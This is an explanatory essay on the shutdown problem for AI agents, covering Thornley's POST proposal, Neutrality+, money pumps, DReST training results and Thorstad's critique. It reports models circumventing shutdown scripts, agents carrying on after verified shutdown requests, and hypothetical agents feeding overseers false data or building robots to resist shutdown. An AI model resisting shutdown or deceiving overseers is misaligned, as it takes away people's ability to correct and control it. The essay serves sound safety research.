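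Developers could train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. In an earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley supports trying this but doubts that it is enough. An agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that developers caught and penalised in training, and later discover another. He therefore looks for preferences that give the agent no reason to interfere.

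### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley has proved that an agent will try to influence the button if it prefers what happens on one side of it to what happens on the other. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem and its assumptions. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Let P be what the agent expects to get if someone presses the button, and U what it expects if nobody does. Thornley assumes that the agent:

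- has the same preference between two options whatever else is on the menu;
- has transitive preferences;
- prefers a higher chance of getting whichever of two things it prefers;
- is indifferent between lotteries that differ only in how they spread probability over things it is indifferent between;
- uses backward induction; and
- doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what comes of it.

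Because of the last assumption, the agent's three options differ only in how likely they make U and P. The agent will therefore try to prevent a press if it prefers U to P, and will press the button itself if it prefers P to U.

Completeness isn't on the list, but it makes such preferences very hard to avoid. Suppose an agent collects coins, and let the letters stand for new outcomes:

- A is early shutdown with five coins, and A− is early shutdown with four.
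- B is late shutdown with five coins, and B− is late shutdown with four.

A useful agent prefers more coins to fewer, so it prefers B to B−. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between A and B only by being indifferent between them. In that case it prefers A to B−, because it prefers B to B−. If it is indifferent between A and B−, it prefers B to A. Either way, it prefers an outcome with one shutdown time to an outcome with the other, so it will sometimes have a reason to interfere with its shutdown.

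Thornley avoids this by training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown, and its length depends on when shutdown happens. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It therefore prefers A to A− and B to B−, but has no preference between either early outcome and either late one, no matter how many coins we add to one side.

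Only the shutdown signal counts as shutdown. If a car disables a robot at step 2 and the signal arrives at step 5, the robot's trajectory is as long as it would have been without the accident. The robot can therefore prefer to wait until the road is clear.

### Paying to stay on

The rejected-option rule can make an agent designed to accept shutdown resist it. Suppose the agent turned down A and is now on course for A−, which is worse than A. It can pay one coin to delay shutdown. Without that payment it would have five coins by the later date (B), so paying leaves it with four (B−). The rule forbids choosing A− after turning down A, so the agent pays to delay shutdown.

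The agent has turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so the rule excludes A−. The rule doesn't exclude B−, because the agent has a preferential gap between A and B−. The agent must therefore pay the coin to stay on. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump with a shutdown time in place of the album.

An agent with no memory of A would choose between A− and B− at random, so it would already pay to delay shutdown in some runs, but the rule makes it pay in every run. The price hardly matters, because late shutdown with a single coin is still not worse than A. If delaying shutdown cost four coins, the rule would require the agent to pay all four. DSM gives the same result, because A and the best available late outcome were both acceptable at the start but A− was not.

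The rule can also make an agent pay to shut down sooner. Suppose the agent turned down B and is now on course for B−, but it can pay a coin to shut down early and get A−. The rule excludes B−, so the agent pays. This is less dangerous than paying to delay shutdown, but it makes the agent less useful, especially if the easiest way to bring about shutdown is to misbehave on purpose.

A person who wanted the agent to keep running could exploit its memory of rejected options by offering it a good early shutdown and, if it declined, a slightly worse one. To avoid a small loss of coins, the agent would refuse the second offer, which is exactly the behavior POST was meant to prevent.

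### When any length is possible

In the coin example, the agent knows exactly when each option leads to shutdown. Thornley argues that competent agents in the wider world never face choices like this, because they give at least a small probability to every possible length of time before shutdown, whatever they do. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero and updated on its evidence in the usual way, no evidence could change its mind. It would also be willing to bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

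Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths. Even resisting and allowing shutdown are then same-length lotteries, because shutdown might come early or late in either case. This also answers the worry that a POST-agent would choose between them at random.

Thornley gets from POST to the agent's choices between lotteries by using a principle about giving something up to change the odds. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar. You wouldn't pay, whether your lack of preference is indifference or a gap. In the same way, an agent with no preference between different lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality.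 If one lottery is at least as good as another conditional on every length, and better conditional on some length, a neutral agent always chooses the first.

His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | If shutdown comes at step 2 | If shutdown comes at step 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
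| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because doing so gives the agent one more paperclip no matter which step it is shut down at. The argument applies whenever resisting uses up resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, and Thornley thinks this is true in almost all cases.

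Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if

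Σ<sub>l</sub> u<sub>l</sub>(X<sub>l</sub>) > Σ<sub>l</sub> u<sub>l</sub>(Y<sub>l</sub>),

where X<sub>l</sub> is what X gives if the length is l, and u<sub>l</sub> measures how much the agent values outcomes of that length. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, and this agent leaves the probabilities out.

The derivation needs an exchange rate between lengths. Developers could train the agent to be indifferent between two gambles with the same even odds of early and late shutdown, where one pays $1 if shutdown is early and the other pays $1 if it is late. Write (0, 3) for the option that pays nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, and (1, 1) for the option that pays $1 either way. The proof that the agent chooses (0, 3) then goes as follows:

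1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.5).
2. By the exchange rate, it is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1, 1.5).
3. By Neutrality, it prefers (1, 1.5) to (1, 1).
4. By transitivity, it prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1).

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can therefore make long-term investments. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't change the chances of shutdown at each moment, although it may know that it can. By choosing the exchange rates, developers can make it act as if those chances took any fixed values they like.

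### Does the coin problem survive?

We can add uncertainty to the coin example. The agent has turned down an offer that would have given it five coins no matter when shutdown came. It can do nothing, which makes early shutdown very likely, or pay a coin to make late shutdown very likely.

| Option | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer it turned down | 5 | 5 | 10 |
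| Do nothing | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If each coin is worth the same at both lengths, an agent with Neutrality+ prefers doing nothing to paying. If it had known this choice was coming, it would have accepted the first offer. If the choice took it by surprise, the rejected-option rule excludes both remaining options, so the agent has to ignore the rule, and it does nothing.

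Neutrality+ gives each same-length lottery a single number, so the agent has complete preferences over all of them, as Thornley points out. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where it chooses between trajectories of definite and different lengths. In deployment, they make the agent ignore the probabilities of different lengths, but it no longer has gaps between its options. The rejected-option rule then almost never applies, because it only affects choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

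This protection depends on the agent treating every length as possible. An agent that rounded small probabilities down to zero would face the original coin example again. The protection also depends on Neutrality+. An agent that was only neutral could have a gap between two same-length lotteries, such as the $1 now and the $3 later, and the rule could then decide its choice.

Thornley gave a similar argument when Wentworth raised trammelling, the worry that repeated choices would fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences. He replied that trammelling can turn a gap into a strict preference but can't reverse an existing strict preference, and that the agent already prefers not resisting. In the paperclip example, trammelling would have to teach the agent to prefer a late shutdown with two paperclips to an early one with one. To learn this, the agent would first need to face a choice between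 those two outcomes alone, with every other outcome given a probability of zero. It would then have to give the other outcomes a positive probability when it later chose between resisting and allowing shutdown, which an agent that updates on its evidence wouldn't do. Thornley said this thinking was new and that he wasn't yet confident about it.

A commenter replied that resisting shutdown might not use up any resources. An AI system might have spare computing capacity, or use fewer resources by sending its overseers false data than by collecting real data. If the capacity really has no other use, a neutral agent has no reason not to spend it on resisting. False data is a bigger problem for Thornley's argument, because lying would leave the agent more resources for its goals however long it ran, so Neutrality would lead it to lie. Thornley suggests that developers can give the agent a reason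 not to resist, for instance by training in an aversion to resisting, and that even a weak and patchy aversion helps. Such an aversion would be enough in the case of spare capacity, but in the case of false data it would have to outweigh what the agent saved by lying.

Thornley discusses two other exceptions. An agent might resist by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. This would be unlikely to matter if there were several independent ways to shut it down. An agent might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects ten paperclips if it resists and survives, but only three if it allows shutdown and survives anyway. Neutrality+ then favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after using very few resources to resist would be even stronger evidence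 of power, so the agent would use very few. In his example, resisting this little raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

### A pump that the gaps don't stop

Agents that satisfy Neutrality+ have a different weakness. Suppose an agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps, and what happens next depends on a coin toss:

- On heads, it earns nothing at step 3 and shuts down at step 4.
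- On tails, humans shut it down at step 3 with probability 80%. Otherwise it earns $3 at step 3 and shuts down at step 4.

Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails, which lowers the 80% to 20%. If shutdown comes at step 3, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If it comes at step 4, the agent has $2.50 on average without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because the coin landed tails in a larger share of those cases. So the agent builds the robot, and would pay up to about 41 cents for it.

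After the toss, the same agent wouldn't give up anything to resist shutdown. It wants to bind itself in advance to do something it won't want to do later. Thornley calls this "managing the news" and shows that it is linked to violating Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which of the two an agent prefers.

Gustafsson's money pump for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity. An agent with Neutrality+ satisfies both when it chooses between the lotteries it faces in deployment, so it can't use the gaps in its preferences to reject the argument. Thornley's rejected-option rule doesn't help either, because it stops counting a rejected option once some uncertainty has resolved, as happens when the coin in the money pump lands.

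Thornley acknowledges that the threat of these pumps might lead neutral agents to change their own preferences. He expects this to be difficult and costly, like building the robot, which the agent doesn't build if it costs $1. A neutral agent would also choose the cheapest method available and spend nothing extra on hiding the change, so humans would probably notice. These reasons suggest the problem would be rare in practice, but unlike the defence of incomplete preferences, they rely on humans watching the agent.

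### Training an agent to have the gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a way of training agents to satisfy POST. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short runs, called mini-episodes, in environments that look the same to it. The whole series is a meta-episode. In each environment, the agent can collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

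λ<sup>N − (i − 1)/k</sup> · (c/m).

Here:

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- N is how often the agent has already chosen this trajectory length in the meta-episode;
- k is the number of lengths available; and
- m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose.

Dividing by m, the highest coin value available at a given trajectory length, removes the reward for delaying shutdown. If the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one collects a coin worth 4, both get the full score. The other factor in the reward shrinks whenever the agent repeats a trajectory length.

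Suppose there are two lengths, two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first mini-episode earns 1. In the second, repeating the same length earns about 0.95 and switching earns about 1.05. The totals are:

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same length | 1.949 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 2.001 |
| Remember the first choice and switch | 2.054 |

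The table shows why the agent must not be able to tell the mini-episodes apart. If it remembered its last choice, the best policy would be to alternate between lengths, with no randomness. Without that memory, the coin toss is the best it can do. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length.

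### Forgetting and remembering

DReST training requires the agent to forget which lengths it chose in earlier mini-episodes, but the agent may remember everything that has happened in the current one. The training is therefore compatible with the defence against money pumps, which requires the agent to know something about what it gave up.

DReST even rewards the agent for using that memory. The coin example can be treated as a single mini-episode that starts with A on offer. If the agent passes up A and ends with A−, it has collected four of the five coins possible with an early shutdown, so it earns 4/5 of the full reward. If it pays to stay on and ends with B−, it has collected the most coins possible with a late shutdown, so it earns the full reward. The best policy therefore always takes B− after passing up A. If another mini-episode starts directly with the choice between A− and B−,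 both earn the full reward, and the best policy is to vary between them.

So DReST teaches an agent to do what the rejected-option rule requires, as long as the agent can tell how the mini-episode began. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give their agents this information by showing them the initial state of the environment as well as the current one at each step, because the number of available lengths and the value of m depend on the initial state. An agent trained this way still learns to pay to stay on in the coin example, a problem that only the move to uncertain lengths removes.

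There is more tension in deployment, where an agent that works over many sessions may need notes about offers it turned down in earlier ones. *The Shutdown Problem* describes a training process in which developers would reset the agent's internal state between episodes and make sure it couldn't learn about past episodes from its environment. An agent trained this way gets no practice at using notes from past episodes to avoid money pumps. Developers could teach this separately, but if the agent had notes during DReST training that revealed which trajectory lengths it chose earlier, it would again have an incentive to alternate between lengths.

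### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. In their main example, the agent had four steps before shutdown, or eight if it pressed the delay button, and could collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3. With later rewards slightly discounted, the best policy was to collect the coin worth 2 on the short trajectory and the coin worth 3 on the long one. They trained the DReST agents for 131,072 mini-episodes, in groups of 64, and compared them with agents rewarded only with the value of each coin they collected.

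The DReST agents learned to vary their choice of length and to collect coins effectively at each length, and they needed few extra mini-episodes to learn the coin collecting. But each agent learned only one gridworld by trial and error, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones.

Cullen and colleagues tested this with neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted version of a training gridworld. They also fine-tuned language models on 400 written versions of the task. One prompt offers a coin worth 2 without the delay button and a coin worth 4 with it. The ideal agent takes each coin half the time, and never presses the button to collect the smaller coin.

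The agents received two scores from 0 to 1. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its length choices, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), which reaches 1 when an agent chooses each of two lengths half the time.

| Trained agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
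| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would score 0.75 on neutrality, so the neural networks still leaned noticeably towards one length in many gridworlds. Their usefulness was higher than that of agents with ordinary rewards, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, which are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices may have reduced overfitting to the training gridworlds.

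Random choice between lengths is only a means to Neutrality, the property that keeps an agent from resisting shutdown. A LessWrong post on the same study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a more direct test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. DReST training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before the training, paying was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Afterwards, the figures were 1% and 0%.

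This is encouraging, since the models hadn't trained on such choices. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models paid between a fifth and a third of the time. Thornley relies on agents being competent to get from random choice in training to Neutrality in deployment, and these results suggest that the training alone gets current models only part of the way.

### Is the problem hard enough to justify the cost?

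Thorstad doubts that the case for such measures is strong enough. He objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might lead to something very bad, and an agent that cares about human preferences will distinguish ignoring a request from interfering with a button before anyone has asked for anything. The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to interfering with the button in itself, which may no longer be true after a request. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

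Thornley doesn't rely on this because developers may fail to give an agent the goals they intended. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe.

He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the study he considers most comprehensive, by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that the study used a single task, that most of the trouble came from one model, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

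Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, have since tested a much wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another set of computer tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for any model on one of these sets, at 11.7%. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task.

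These results address the complaint about relying on a single task, and no model complied every time. But none of the tests involved a catastrophe, and most models almost always stopped. The failures also mostly concern whether an agent obeys a shutdown request it has already received. POST is supposed to keep the agent from acting beforehand to stop people from making or enforcing the request. Developers would have to separately train agents to obey the request itself.

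Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents less capable, which he calls a high safety tax. In a gridworld where pressing the delay button gives access to far more coins, an ordinary agent always presses it, while a DReST agent presses it only half of the time. If the coins are worth 2 and 4, for example, the ordinary agent always gets 4 and the DReST agent gets 3 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the coins on the long trajectory become more valuable. With two possible lengths, though, the DReST agent never loses more than half of the ordinary agent's total on average, since it still takes the long trajectory half of the time. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that maximised its total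 coins would prefer longer trajectories and might resist shutdown.

Thorstad compares a DReST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already replied to a similar comparison, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This shows that the agent is consistent, but Thorstad objects that people would often want it to have that preference.

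In deployment, the agent wouldn't choose at random how long to run before shutdown, because each of its options could lead to any length. The drawback would be recklessness. Thornley's example is an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3. A neutral agent steals, because that leaves it $1 richer than working would, whenever shutdown comes.

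Thornley accepts this drawback, but replies that an agent that steals and allows shutdown is much less dangerous than one that steals and resists shutdown. Developers can also shut down the first agent and retrain it to dislike stealing, after which it will choose to work.

*The Shutdown Problem* contains a stronger reply, that an agent can't accept shutdown without also being reckless. Suppose humans are about to shut an agent down, and it can either earn $2 now or spend part of its effort on disabling the button and earn only $1. Disabling the button has the same money and timing as working, and leaving it alone has the same money and timing as stealing, so an agent that cares only about money and timing must make the same choice in both cases. If it gives up a dollar to avoid shutdown by being honest, it will also give up a dollar to disable the button.

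An agent could treat the two cases differently if it also disliked interfering with the button. Developers who could reliably train that dislike wouldn't need to accept Thorstad's safety tax, but Thornley proposed POST because he doubts they can.
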